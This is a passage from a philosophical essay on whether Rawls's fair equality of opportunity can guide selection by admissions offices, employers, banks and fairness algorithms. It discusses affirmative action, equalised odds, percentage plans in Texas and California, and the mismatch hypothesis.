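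Selectors also face a privacy problem. Roemer notes that Elizabeth Anderson and the philosopher Norman Daniels objected to intrusive judgements about how responsible people are. Roemer replies that a health ministry could collect private details from a small random sample of patients, use them to design its policy, and treat everyone with the same disease alike. An admissions office can't do this, because it has to assign every applicant to a type before it can rank them. Finer and fairer types require the office to know more about each family.

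### Scores read in context

American universities have tried a less formal approach, in which admissions officers read an applicant's scores alongside information about her school and neighbourhood. The College Board, which runs the SAT, piloted a tool that rated an applicant's surroundings with a single number, which journalists called an adversity score. In 2019 its chief executive, David Coleman, told the Associated Press that using a single number had been a mistake. The revised tool, Landscape, showed separate facts, such as a school's advanced courses and the local crime rate, and left the SAT score unchanged.

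The College Board's *Landscape* page described the tool as a free resource that gave admissions officers consistent information about every applicant's school and neighbourhood. An officer would see that Bella had scored 5 at a school with few resources and would decide what to make of it. The tool did not add 4 points to her score or rank her within a type. This avoids a false impression of precision, but it leaves each officer to apply a correction that nobody else can inspect. The information was also coarse, since it described places rather than families. If Bella and Brian lived on the same street and went to the same school, Landscape would show the same background for both and omit Brian's tutor.

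The College Board has since ended the programme, as TheGrio's *College Board quietly eliminates tool designed to find low-income, high-achieving students* reported in September 2025. Two years earlier, the Supreme Court had struck down affirmative action in college admissions, and universities had begun looking for ways to build diverse classes without directly considering race. According to Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure*, the College Board did not directly cite federal pressure as its reason. But Edward Blum, whose organisation had won the Supreme Court case, warned universities about tools that let them consider "race by proxy".

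Blum's objection concerns who chooses the types. School and neighbourhood are useful signs of unequal opportunity, but in a segregated country they also correlate with race. In 2024, Roemer observed that American universities had often replaced race with socio-economic disadvantage as the circumstance they considered. Even this replacement is contested, as the dispute over Landscape shows. The University of Michigan's *CSHPE PhD student Julius DiLorenzo co-authors op-ed* (2025) describes an op-ed in which DiLorenzo and his co-authors took the opposite side from Blum. They argued that a shift toward standardised measures would make selective admissions less fair.

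Fishkin suggested on the Stone Center podcast that selectors could take the more limited step of studying which criteria mainly favour the children of highly educated parents. Some criteria depend more than others on the opportunities applicants have had. A university might find, for example, that two tests predict its students' grades equally well, but that expensive coaching raises scores on only one of them. It could then drop the coachable test without estimating anyone's native talent.

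## Whether a fair competition may set aside real qualifications

Suppose a hospital could measure native talent and willingness to work perfectly. Ruth, the cleaner's daughter, and Clara, the surgeon's daughter, apply for the same surgical post, and the hospital finds that they are equal in both. But Clara has had better teachers and more hours in the operating theatre, and she makes fewer mistakes. On the competition reading, the hospital should ignore this difference because it comes from unequal developmental opportunities, even though its patients have an obvious reason to want Clara.

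### Open positions and equal prospects

Each woman can appeal to one part of Rawls's principle. The first part keeps positions open to all and, as most readers understand it, gives them to the best-qualified applicants, which favours Clara. The second part requires equal prospects for people with the same talent and willingness, and Ruth's prospects have been worse than Clara's all her life. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on equality of opportunity identifies a possible tension between the two parts. Developed skill makes someone qualified, but under the second part an advantage in developed skill is unfair if class produced it.

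The tension largely disappears in a society that satisfies the second part. If Ruth and Clara had received the same schooling and training, the hospital could hire whoever was the better surgeon without rewarding anyone's class. In an unjust society, the hospital may have to choose between the two parts, and Rawls never said explicitly which should take priority.

Robert Taylor, who also defended the priority of fair equality of opportunity, thinks that the formal rule of careers open to talents comes first in a just society. In *Rawlsian Affirmative Action* (2009), he points out that Rawls introduced his principle by adding a further condition to this rule. In the *Restatement*, Rawls also counted careers open to talents, but not the rest of the principle, among the constitutional essentials. Taylor suggests that the formal rule ranks higher because a society that let race or sex decide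 who got a post would publicly mark some citizens as inferior and damage their self-respect.

Meshelski, in *Procedural Justice and Affirmative Action* (2016), argues instead that fair equality of opportunity replaces the formal rule. She thinks equal prospects would take priority in any conflict between the two, making the formal rule redundant. On her reading, the constitution should guarantee people a right to be considered for any job they are qualified for, but employers have no duty to hire strictly on merit.

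This is a plausible account of what "open" means, but the argument from redundancy fails. A lower-ranked rule still matters where the higher one doesn't settle the question, as with the difference principle in Rawls's ranking. In Arneson's example of two hostile groups that hire only their own members, prospects are equal, so the discrimination violates only the requirement of open positions.

Taylor does not apply his ranking to unjust societies, because he thinks a government that always put the formal rule first could never deal with the disadvantages left by past discrimination. So neither he nor Meshelski believes that Rawls's principle forbids every departure from the formal rule.

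### What employers and banks need

Arif Khan and colleagues (2021) object to the competition reading on behalf of decision-makers. An employer needs staff who are qualified, "not candidates who would have been qualified under different circumstances", and a bank needs borrowers who will repay. An estimate of someone's qualifications becomes less useful to either of them the further it departs from what she can actually do.

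Suppose a bank earns £100 on each loan that a borrower repays and loses £600 on each default. An applicant has a 70 per cent chance of repaying, but it would have been 95 per cent if she had gone to a better school and found a steadier job. At 95 per cent, lending to her would earn the bank £65 on average. At her actual 70 per cent, the bank loses £110 on average, however unfair the reasons for her lower chance. Statistical parity caused a similar problem in the example of the 200 applicants, where it gave 15 places to unqualified people.

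An employer sometimes ought to ignore a qualification that is useful to the business. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a restaurant owner whose customers are mostly racist. The owner has no racial prejudice, but would lose those customers by hiring a waiter from a minority they despise. Philosophers call a trait a "reaction qualification" when it matters because of how customers respond to it. Many reaction qualifications are harmless, such as a comedian's ability to make an audience laugh. In the restaurant, though, a ban on racial discrimination requires the owner to ignore a trait that does affect how well a waiter would serve the business.

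Being white helps a waiter at the restaurant only because the customers are prejudiced, but patients would benefit from Clara's surgical skill even if everyone were perfectly just. She wrongs nobody by having that skill, although the way she acquired it was unfair to Ruth. The restaurant case therefore shows that fairness can override a selector's interests, but not that it should do so whenever a skill was unequally acquired.

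Employers also have some control over which qualifications they need. The encyclopedia entry describes a hypothetical factory with four workstations, which require strength, quick thinking, dexterity and attention to detail. If each worker stays at one station, the factory should hire specialists. If workers move between stations all day, it should hire adaptable people. The employer can hire the best qualified applicants under either arrangement, but which applicants those are depends on the arrangement.

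Training can also make up for missing qualifications, if someone will pay for it. Arif Khan and colleagues note that a company pays the whole cost of training an employee, whereas a university shares the cost with its students. They think this gives universities a strong incentive to consider applicants' potential. A bank has much less reason to consider it when a loan is due next year.

### What Rawls may have thought about affirmative action

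Debate about whether Rawls's theory allows selectors to depart from the formal rule has mostly concerned affirmative action for women and racial minorities. Rawls wrote almost nothing on the subject, so the evidence for his own view is second-hand. According to Samuel Freeman, Rawls said in lectures that preferential treatment might be a proper remedy for the present effects of past discrimination. It would have to be temporary, because Rawls thought it incompatible with fair equality of opportunity in a just society.

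According to Taylor, the philosopher Thomas Nagel largely agrees with this account in *John Rawls and Affirmative Action* (2003). Nagel also recalls that Rawls, in a conversation after the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *Bakke*, a case about race in university admissions, stressed the importance of defending affirmative action's constitutionality. But "affirmative action" covers policies as different as scholarships for poor students and quotas.

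Taylor adapts a list of five kinds of policy from Nagel's earlier work and argues that Rawls's theory treats them as follows.

| Policy | In a just society | In an unjust society |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on discrimination | Required | Required |
| Monitoring, outreach and sensitivity training | Only in special circumstances | Probably required |
| Extra training, mentoring and funding | Ruled out | Allowed |
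| Bonus points in selection | Ruled out | Almost always ruled out |
| Quotas | Ruled out | Almost always ruled out |

Nagel had made the basic argument for the last two policies in a 1973 paper. Injustice leaves some people at a disadvantage when they compete for jobs, and special training can't remove all of that disadvantage. A selector who considers only qualifications therefore lets the injustice affect who gets the jobs. The only alternative is to compensate the disadvantaged people in the selection itself.

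### Taylor's argument against bonus points

Taylor replies that nobody could know how much compensation to give. His argument has five steps.

1. Fair equality of opportunity is meant to make the distribution of jobs a matter of pure procedural justice, so there is no independent standard for the right result.
2. A fair distribution is therefore whatever results when people actually carry out a fair procedure.
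3. Bonus points and quotas are supposed to move the actual result towards the one that a fair competition would have produced.
4. Nobody knows what that result would have been, because nobody has held the fair competition. If society could hold one, it would no longer need the correction.
5. Policies in an unjust society may depart from the letter of Rawls's principles, but they must keep to their spirit, which here means relying on fair procedures.

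Taylor argues that bonus points for disadvantaged applicants aim at a particular result, even if they are defended as only a head start. Choosing between a bonus of 4, 7 or 15 points out of 100 requires a way to measure disadvantages as different as discrimination, poverty, and a lack of role models or information. The only common measure he can find is their effect on who gets selected. He allows extra training and funding because a government can compare two schools' computers, libraries and teachers without knowing how many of their pupils should reach university.

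Another possible reply is that a fair competition would select each group in proportion to its numbers. Taylor answers that disproportionate shares can arise without unfairness. Jews made up about 2 per cent of the American population but 5 per cent of university faculty, and it would be absurd to attribute their larger share to unfair advantages, given how much discrimination they have suffered.

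One objection is that a rough idea of the fair result may be good enough. Taylor answers with a simple model. Suppose a minority holds 5 per cent of the jobs in a profession, and we treat its fair share as normally distributed around a best estimate of 13 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A quota of 13 per cent would make matters worse if the fair share were below 9 per cent, since it would then be closer to 5 than to 13. The probability of this is about 16 per cent.

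Taylor thinks a state should generally not take such a risk, just as a court should let a guilty person go free rather than punish an innocent one. Sixteen per cent is only an illustration, but in that case the quota would have an 84 per cent chance of bringing the profession closer to fairness. A smaller quota that raised the share from 5 to 7 per cent would be a mistake only if the fair share were below 6 per cent, and the chance of that is about 4 per cent.

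Taylor himself allows small, temporary quotas if the fair share is almost certainly much higher than the present one and milder policies can't work without them. His example is firefighting, where two decades of milder policies had failed to end harassment, and qualified women were understandably reluctant to join. A small quota might bring in enough women to change firehouse culture, and milder policies could then work without it.

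The hospital's perfect measure of talent would also weaken Taylor's argument, because it would give selectors much of the knowledge he says they lack. Nobody would know which careers people would have chosen in a just society, but the hospital would at least know that Ruth was as talented and willing as Clara. Taylor's remaining reason for hiring Clara would be the value of the formal rule itself, which he thinks must sometimes be set aside in an unjust society.

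### Replies to Taylor

Meshelski rejects Taylor's account of procedural justice. She argues that for Rawls, we judge results by the procedures that led to them but also judge procedures by their results. Before 1954, for example, a basketball team that was ahead could keep the ball. Team owners worried that this would bore audiences, so the league gave teams 24 seconds to shoot. Nobody thinks the league treated the players unjustly by changing the rules to get a better kind of game. She thinks a university may likewise change its admissions rules if it finds the results unsatisfactory.

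Meshelski's reading has some support in the text, since Rawls wrote that the outcome is just "at least so long as it is within a certain range". But he also wrote that a fair procedure makes its outcome fair "whatever it is", which fits Taylor's reading better. Meshelski admits that nothing in Rawls's remarks clearly rules out the other interpretation.

She is more convincing about what we can know. Nobody can say how many Black students a particular university would admit if American history had been free of racism. But she argues that the student population across all American universities would be closer to the makeup of the country than it is now, if other factors, including what people value, were held constant. This suggests the direction of the error, though it doesn't determine how many bonus points an applicant should get.

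If procedural justice allows preferring Black applicants, Meshelski must also say whether it allows preferring white applicants. She answers that it depends on the results. An elite university that capped Black students at 1 per cent of its intake would act unjustly, because the cap would add to the disadvantages Black people already face. But a small firm that turned away every Black applicant might have no measurable effect on anyone's overall prospects, and other principles would have to explain why this was wrong. The requirement of open positions explains it directly, which is a good reason to keep that requirement as a separate part of Rawls's principle.

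Andrew Valls, whose view Meshelski reports, accepts more of Taylor's account but thinks that pure procedural justice is the wrong standard for an unjust society. This seems to be the better reply. Rawls's comparison with gambling requires fair starting conditions, which Ruth and Clara never had. If the unjust background prevents us from calling the result of a corrected competition fair, it also rules out calling the uncorrected result fair. Taylor therefore needs a further reason to prefer the uncorrected result, and he claims that the state does worse by causing injustice than by failing to remove it. That reason is weaker when the competition is for places at a state university, because the state is already choosing who gets in.

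Other writers avoid the dispute about selection. Matthew (2017), in *Rawls and racial justice*, argues that if past injustice has left one racial group poorer, implementing fair equality of opportunity will itself repair some of the damage. A government that gave poor Black children the same chances as equally talented rich children would have to undo part of what segregation did to them. This strengthens the case for better schools but doesn't settle whom the hospital should hire.

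*Nonideal Justice, Fairness, and Affirmative Action* defends affirmative action in a Rawlsian framework on the grounds that it increases some people's ability to exercise their basic liberties. This justification doesn't require anyone to know what a fair admissions process would have produced. It also doesn't support the competition reading, since it doesn't treat admissions as a way of finding the most talented and motivated applicants.

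### Public attitudes to preferential algorithms

Americans are divided about preferential selection by software. For *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) ran two online experiments with 1,193 US residents, one about choosing job applicants to interview and the other about releasing defendants on bail. Each participant read about one algorithm, which either favoured historically marginalised groups ("affirmative"), favoured historically privileged groups ("discriminatory"), treated all groups alike ("fair"), or came with no description of how it treated groups. The descriptions that participants read left out the researchers' labels "affirmative" and "discriminatory".

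On average, participants in both experiments rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones. In the hiring experiment, they rated the affirmative algorithm above the discriminatory one on average. Liberals rated it about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, participants on average rated the affirmative algorithm no better than the discriminatory one, though non-white participants rated it higher than white participants did.

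The researchers also told some participants that the hiring or bail system had long discriminated against marginalised groups, but this had no significant effect on their ratings. Lima and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes partly from different beliefs about who is marginalised. In the hiring experiment, liberals named racial minorities, poor people and several other groups as marginalised more often. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that changing those beliefs would change anyone's view of the algorithm.

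The affirmative algorithm in the hiring experiment gave preference only among applicants with similar qualifications. An algorithm that followed the competition reading would sometimes have to choose a less qualified applicant, as in the case of Ruth and Clara. The experiments didn't test this stronger preference, but conservatives who rejected the milder one would probably reject it too, and liberals might also support it less.

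### Correcting a test that predicts badly

Bonus points can help select the best-qualified applicants. Fishkin's "formal-plus" equality of opportunity adds points for a group if a test underestimates how well its members will perform. Suppose a hospital's entrance test includes questions about expensive equipment that Ruth's medical school couldn't afford. If doctors from that school perform better than their scores predict, adding points corrects the test's error without setting aside a real qualification, and helps the hospital choose better doctors.

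Arif Khan and colleagues (2022) express formal-plus as a requirement of equal error rates across groups, such as equalised odds. Formal-plus isn't quite the same as equal error rates, because a given test result can predict performance equally well in each group even when the error rates differ. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups take a test. In both groups, 80 per cent of those who pass would do well in the job, compared with 20 per cent of those who fail. The only difference is that 70 people pass in group A and 30 in group B.

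| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would do well and pass | 56 | 24 |
| Would do well but fail | 6 | 14 |
| Would do badly but pass | 14 | 6 |
| Would do badly and fail | 24 | 56 |

Among people who would do well, 90 per cent of those in A pass (56 of 62) but only 63 per cent of those in B (24 of 38), so the test fails equalised odds. However, it doesn't underestimate people in B relative to people in A with the same result. If an employer accepted some people in B who failed in order to equalise the error rates, it would be choosing people with a 20 per cent chance of doing well. Fishkin's bonus points were supposed to make predictions more accurate, but this adjustment would not.

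The same conflict arose over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that its errors were unequal, overestimating the risk of Black defendants and underestimating that of white defendants. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk for both groups. Arif Khan and colleagues, who think nobody should use COMPAS, treat Northpointe's standard as the formal rule and ProPublica's as formal-plus. The table shows how both sides could be right about the numbers.

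Researchers can test the claim that the SAT underestimates less privileged students by looking at later grades, as in Bella's case. They could use all students' scores to predict their grades, and then calculate for each group the average of

actual grade − predicted grade.

A positive average means that the test underestimated the group, and a negative one means that it overestimated it.

The chart of score gaps that Arif Khan and colleagues cite can't settle the matter, because it leaves out university grades and family income. The fact that wealthy students buy coaching can't settle it either, because coaching might raise a student's score without improving her later work, or it might teach her mathematics that she goes on to use.

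Even a good study of grades would need careful interpretation. A highly selective university might admit poor students with modest scores only if their applications were exceptional in other ways. If they then got better grades than their scores predicted, this might reflect how the university chose them rather than a fault in the test. Or poor students might do only as well as predicted because they had to take paid work during term. Formal-plus would give them no bonus, although they might have done much better with more money.

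### A minimum qualification and a lottery

Arif Khan and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where the conflict is real. For example, a law firm hiring paralegals could require training and certification, choose by lottery among all the applicants who meet that standard, and then train the people it hires. The firm gets staff who can do the work, and candidates who went to better schools gain nothing from any further advantage their schooling gave them.

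Suppose 80 certified applicants compete for eight posts. Sixty come from wealthy families and 20 from poor ones, and the eight with the best records are all wealthy. Under the formal rule, those eight get the posts. A lottery gives each applicant a 10 per cent chance, so on average six posts go to wealthy applicants and two to poor ones.

The firm gives up whatever the best eight would have added to its work. How much this matters depends on the job. If some training soon brings certified paralegals to about the same level, the firm loses little by using the lottery. For surgeons, differences above the minimum standard can matter a great deal to patients.

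The lottery also ignores differences that Rawls would count. An exceptionally talented applicant who studied every evening has the same chance as one who barely passed the course. The firm ignores all qualifications above the minimum, whether the applicant earned them or owes them to her parents, although Arif Khan and colleagues say that it doesn't have to ignore the undeserved part of anyone's qualifications.

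Under the minimum standard, earlier inequality still affects who gets hired. If the wealthy and poor populations were the same size and equally talented and willing, a wealthy person would still be three times as likely to become a paralegal, because three times as many wealthy people got certified. A lower standard would let more people into the lottery but increase the risk of hiring someone who couldn't do the work.

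A selector can sometimes make a standard depend less on applicants' money without lowering the standard. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a software company that stops requiring a university degree. Instead, it gives all applicants a short programming assignment and then holds a lottery among those who pass. This admits people who taught themselves to code because they couldn't afford university. Someone who never had a computer at home, or the free time to learn, would probably still fail the assignment.

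## Why a selection decision comes too late to equalise opportunity

An applicant may fail the software company's programming assignment because she never had a computer at home. She needed one years before she applied. The company can make the assignment easier or hire her without it, but neither change will teach her to program by her first day at work. This is the main reason to doubt that Rawls's principle can be a rule for competitions. In lecture slides, Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich write that statistical parity and equalised odds "distort" the principle, because an algorithm makes its decision when it is "already too late" to equalise developmental opportunities. In *Algorithmic fairness continued*, a lecture at New York University, Emily Black (2025) likewise told students that the two measures do not put the principle into practice, even if the field believes they do.

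The argument has three premises.

1. Fair equality of opportunity requires equally talented and willing people to have equal access to developmental opportunities, such as schooling.
2. People have these opportunities before the competition.
3. A selection rule changes who gets the places, but not what the applicants have had a chance to learn.

If all three are true, no selection rule can satisfy the principle by itself. Some rules are still better than others because they are less biased or more accurate.

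Rawls wanted people to have a chance at more than a place, since he also valued doing skilled work well, which takes training. This is a reply to anyone who objects to the first premise because Rawls's sentence mentions "prospects of success" and not schools. On their view, selectors who could see talent might give talented people from every class the same chance of a place without any change to the schools. The slides describe a similar "starting gate" interpretation, on which selectors in a fair contest judge people by the qualifications they would have had in a fair world.

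The third premise is open to the objection that people respond to selection rules in advance. In 1997, Texas passed a law guaranteeing a place at any of its public universities to pupils in the top tenth of their high school class. Cullen, Long and Reback, in *Jockeying for Position*, point out that pupils could improve their chances by choosing a school with weaker classmates. Some families did so, though the effect was small, according to *Winners and Losers?* (Black, Denning and Rothstein, 2020). A more welcome response would be for pupils at poor schools to work harder because they now had a realistic chance of a good university. Either response changes what later applicants learn, so the third premise is strictly true only of people who have already applied, though a new admissions rule doesn't itself provide a physics teacher to a school without one.

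The second premise is the most vulnerable, because many competitions are for places that teach people something.

### The two hundred applicants again

In the example of the 200 applicants, groups A and B had the same talent and willingness, but A's better schools had produced 50 qualified people and B's only 20. Suppose the selector can see everyone's talent and qualifications perfectly. She fills the 70 places with 35 talented people from each group, taking the qualified ones first. Talented people in both groups then have a 70 per cent chance of a place. All 35 appointees from A can do the job, but 15 of the 35 from B can't, because B has only 20 qualified people. Better information about talent would not help, because the selector already has all of it.

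An employer with few enough posts can equalise talented people's chances of getting them without better schools, but employers as a whole can't, because B has too few qualified people. An employer with 40 posts could appoint 20 people from each group who were both talented and qualified. Talented people would have a 40 per cent chance in each group, and every appointee could do the job. But this would use up B's qualified people, so a second employer that wanted qualified staff for 30 posts would have to appoint the 30 qualified members of A who were left. Between them, the two employers would appoint 80 per cent of the talented people in A and 40 per cent of those in B, as they would have if neither had tried to equalise chances.

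In the original example, giving B schools as good as A's would solve the problem. If each group has 50 qualified people and the selector draws 70 of these 100 at random, it selects 35 from each group on average.

| In each group of 100 | Appointed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 35 | 15 |
| Unqualified | 0 | 50 |

Parity and equalised odds hold, and talented people in either group have a 56 per cent chance of being appointed. Predictive value parity holds too, because in each group all the appointees are qualified, as are 15 of the 65 rejected applicants.

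The measures agree because the base rates are now equal, at 50 per cent. If qualified applicants are selected at the same rate in every group, and unqualified applicants are also selected at the same rate in every group, the groups' overall selection rates will be equal.

This doesn't require a perfect test. Suppose 80 per cent of qualified people and 10 per cent of unqualified people pass, whatever their group.

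| | A | B with poor schools | B with A's schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people who pass | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Unqualified people who pass | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Share of the group who pass | 45% | 24% | 45% |
| Share of passes who are qualified | 89% | 67% | 89% |

The test satisfies equalised odds in all three columns. But with poor schools, B has a lower pass rate than A, and a pass is a less reliable sign of qualification in B. Better schools remove both differences without any change to the test. Carey and Wu, citing earlier proofs, explain that error rates and the reliability of predictions can both be equal across groups only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Even perfect predictions would not produce statistical parity when base rates differ, as the warrior society shows.

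Arif Khan and colleagues (2022) treat base rates as a rough measure of people's life chances, and conclude that the fairness measures conflict because those life chances are unequal. This fits the example well, but equal base rates do not prove that schooling was fair. Suppose B's 50 qualified people were 20 talented ones and 30 untalented ones whose parents had found them the best teachers. All three measures would still agree, but talented people in B would have a 28 per cent chance, compared with 56 per cent in A.

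Equalising the schools also lowers the chances of A's talented members, which were 80 per cent when they faced less competition. Like the selection decision, it comes too late for the 30 talented but unqualified people in B who are applying now, so any help they get must come from somewhere else.

### How early the gap opens

People's chances don't all diverge at school. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) studied when the gap appears in one career, inventing. They linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million people who had applied for or received a patent. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes.

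The researchers also had test scores for children who had attended New York City's public schools. Among these children, 1.93 in every 1,000 from the richest fifth of families became inventors, compared with 0.52 in every 1,000 of the others. The researchers then estimated what the poorer children's rate would be if they had the same spread of maths scores as the richer ones. They sorted children into twenty bands by their scores in third grade, at about age eight, and calculated the rate at which poorer children in each band became inventors. They then averaged those rates, weighting each band by its share of the richer children. This raised the poorer children's rate to 0.96 and reduced the gap from 1.41 to 0.97, so third-grade maths scores predicted 31 per cent of the gap.

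By eighth grade, at about thirteen, the scores predicted 48 per cent of the gap. The share rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year. Extended in a straight line, it would be 5.7 per cent at birth and 60.1 per cent at the end of high school. Bell and colleagues offer these two extrapolations only as an illustration, since the gap may develop differently at ages they couldn't observe.

This is what we would expect if poorer children started almost level and then fell behind because of worse schools and surroundings. But Bell and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that tests at later ages may be better at detecting ability that was already there. The third-grade figure also does not measure native talent, because the children had already spent eight years in very different homes.

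Even eighth-grade maths scores left unexplained about half the gap in who becomes an inventor between children from richer and poorer families. Among children in the top 5 per cent for third-grade maths, those from richer families were still more than twice as likely to become inventors as those from poorer families. Third-grade maths scores accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the gap between men and women, and eighth-grade scores for 8.5 per cent.

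Part of the explanation seems to be whether children meet inventors. Among children whose families moved to areas with more inventors, Bell and colleagues found that those who moved younger were more likely to become inventors themselves. They estimate that moving a child from an area like New Orleans to one like Austin would raise the child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37 per cent. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if women in their area did, but men's inventions in that field had no such effect.

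Like Fishkin's girl in Florida, a child who never thinks of becoming an inventor will not apply for the relevant degree or job, however well selectors judge talent and motivation.

Bell and colleagues also looked at the ten colleges whose students were most likely to become inventors. At these colleges, 7.1 per cent of students from the richest 1 per cent of families became inventors, compared with 4.0 per cent of students from below-median families. This ratio of less than two to one is smaller than the national ratio of ten to one, and they conclude that most of the national gap comes from things that happen before people start work. However, poorer students who reach such colleges are unusual, and the colleges may themselves have helped them catch up, in which case admission at eighteen is late but still useful.

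### Places that teach

People compete for university places and apprenticeships largely to learn. These competitions come after some developmental opportunities and before others, so the second premise is false as a general claim.

In their 2021 paper, Arif Khan and colleagues arrange decisions along a spectrum, from those that reward qualifications people already have to those that help people build new ones. At one end is a king who holds a footrace to see whether anyone can outrun him. He has no interest in training the winner, so Khan and colleagues think the formal rule may be enough, even if aristocrats run with many servants to help them and peasants run barefoot. A televised singing contest falls in between. The judges listen without seeing the singers, which protects the formal rule, but they also favour contestants who would benefit from coaching and from performing to an audience.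 University admissions are closer to the other end.

The 2022 paper's proposal to give disadvantaged students tutoring and scholarships along with their places is a forward-looking reading of Rawls. Suppose Ruth and Clara apply to medical school at eighteen, each at the same percentile among applicants from her own background. Under a luck egalitarian approach, the school would admit both and do nothing more, although Ruth would probably have to work much harder than Clara to do equally well. On the forward-looking reading, the school would also help Ruth catch up.

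Estimating talent from percentiles has all the problems of ranking people within types. The extra help is more convincing, but it isn't a selection rule. The school could tutor Ruth whatever rule it had used to admit her, and on the forward-looking reading, admitting her without tutoring would be a failure. This reading avoids the lateness argument by requiring the selector to teach as well as select, so it is still true that no selection rule satisfies the principle by itself.

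A selector that also teaches has reason to look for the applicants who would gain most from a place. Suppose that a college has 40 places for the original 200 applicants and can make any talented person qualified. Under the formal rule, it would admit people who are already qualified. Under the competition reading, it would choose among all 100 talented people regardless of their qualifications. But the college would do most to equalise opportunity by admitting the 40 talented people who are not yet qualified, 30 from B and 10 from A, because every talented person in both groups would then be qualified. These 40 are the best candidates for this college, and neither rule picks them out.

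All this assumes that disadvantaged students benefit from being admitted. According to the mismatch hypothesis, a selective university may harm students who arrive poorly prepared, because the teaching is too fast for them and they would have learned more somewhere less demanding. If that is true of Ruth, admitting her to the medical school could prevent her from getting a degree she would have earned elsewhere.

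### What happened to students in Texas and California

Percentage plans offer a partial test of the mismatch hypothesis. They guarantee university places to the top pupils of each high school, so they rank pupils within each school rather than across the state. In effect, each school is a type. These rankings don't measure native talent, and a guaranteed place doesn't include tutoring, but the plans show what happens when a university admits high-ranking pupils from schools that used to send it very few.

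Texas introduced its plan after a court banned affirmative action at its universities. Black and colleagues studied pupils who left high school between 1996 and 2002, including two years before the plan took effect. The state had no records of class rank for the early years, so they trained a model on later applicants to predict who was in the top tenth from test scores, courses taken, absences and features of the school, and then compared three groups.

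- "Pulled In" students were probably in the top tenth at schools that had sent few students to the University of Texas at Austin, the state's most selective public university.
- "Pushed Out" students were probably below the top tenth at schools that had sent many.
- A control group had about the same chance of attending Austin before and after the plan.

The researchers measured how much each of the first two groups changed when the plan began, and subtracted the change in the control group over the same years. This isolates the plan's effect if all three groups would have followed the same trend without the plan. The researchers had only two earlier years of data to check that assumption.

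| Change after the plan, in percentage points | Pulled In | Pushed Out |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled at Austin | +5.3 | −3.7 |
| Graduated from Austin within six years | +3.9 | −2.1 |
| Graduated from any public four-year university in Texas | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The extra students at Austin had a graduation rate of about 74 per cent (3.9 divided by 5.3), almost the same as the university's average of 75 per cent. The same calculation gives 57 per cent for the students who lost places. They mostly went to less selective public colleges and were about as likely to get a degree as before. On one measure, Pulled In students earned about 5.5 per cent more nine to eleven years after high school, but other measures showed no clear gain, and the difference had disappeared by years thirteen to fifteen. The study found no sign that Pushed Out students earned less.

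So Austin seems to have given places to students who benefited from them, with little harm to the students who lost them. The researchers can't fully explain this, but they suggest that Pushed Out students may have had more family support and so depended less on their university. It is also possible that much of the benefit to Pulled In students came from going to college at all, since publicity about the plan may have encouraged some who would not otherwise have gone.

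*Do Bans on Affirmative Action Hurt Minority Students?* (2010) is less reassuring about the students who lost out in Texas. It finds that the six-year graduation rate of minority students in the second tenth of their class fell by 3.3 percentage points when the plan replaced affirmative action. These students were not the Pushed Out group, whose schools had relatively few disadvantaged minority pupils. The result is also some evidence against the mismatch hypothesis, which predicts that students do better once affirmative action no longer places them in universities that are too hard for them.

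Texas is also a weak test of mismatch because the Pulled In students were already well prepared. Their average test scores were between the 85th and 89th percentiles of the state, higher than those of the Pushed Out students. This is partly because the study used test scores to predict class rank, and so probably missed students with high grades and low scores. The study shows that well-prepared students from poor schools can succeed at a selective university, which is not enough to support the forward-looking reading.

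California provides a harder test. From 2001 to 2011, its plan guaranteed a place at the University of California to the top 4 per cent of pupils at each participating high school, ranked by grades. Four campuses, San Diego, Davis, Irvine and Santa Barbara, gave these pupils a large advantage in admissions. *What is the value of a UC degree for disadvantaged students?*, Bleemer's evaluation for the university, compared applicants just above the 4 per cent line with those just below it. A single grade could decide which side of the line an applicant fell on, so later differences between the two groups probably came from the plan.

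Most applicants just above the line would have gone to the same university anyway, so the evaluation has to scale up the differences to estimate the effect on those who changed university. For example, among applicants from the weaker half of schools, those just above the line went to universities whose graduation rates were 2.8 percentage points higher on average. Only 12.7 per cent of these applicants had changed university because of the plan. If this group accounts for the whole difference, its members moved to universities with graduation rates about 22 points higher on average (2.8 ÷ 0.127).

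The students admitted this way had SAT scores about 150 points below those of their classmates, though their school grades were similar. Bleemer's later paper, *Top Percent Policies and the Return to Postsecondary Selectivity* (2024), places them on average at the 14th percentile of their university peers. Their chance of earning a degree within five years still rose by about 18 percentage points, and their annual wages in California at 28 or 29 were about $20,000 higher than they would otherwise have been. If mismatch were common, it should have shown up in these results.

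These effects are very large, but they apply only to students near the line. Other studies have found smaller effects. Burland, Delaney and colleagues (2026) report in *Degrees of Mobility* that Mountjoy (2026) found gains of roughly two percentage points in six-year graduation and 1 per cent in earnings at admission cut-offs for public universities in Texas. They criticise cut-off studies for failing to separate the benefit of a better university from the drawback of being one of its weaker students. This is an advantage when testing the mismatch hypothesis, because the combined effect is what matters to someone in Ruth's position. In Bleemer's study, the combined effect was clearly positive.

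Mismatch could also push students out of difficult subjects without stopping them from graduating. Black and colleagues cite Arcidiacono, Aucejo and Hotz (2016), who found that marginally admitted students in California were less likely to graduate in science. In Texas, the Pulled In students' likelihood of earning a science degree fell by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be random variation. Ruth wants to be a surgeon, so a rise in overall graduation rates would not fully reassure her.

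### Whether a place is enough without tutoring

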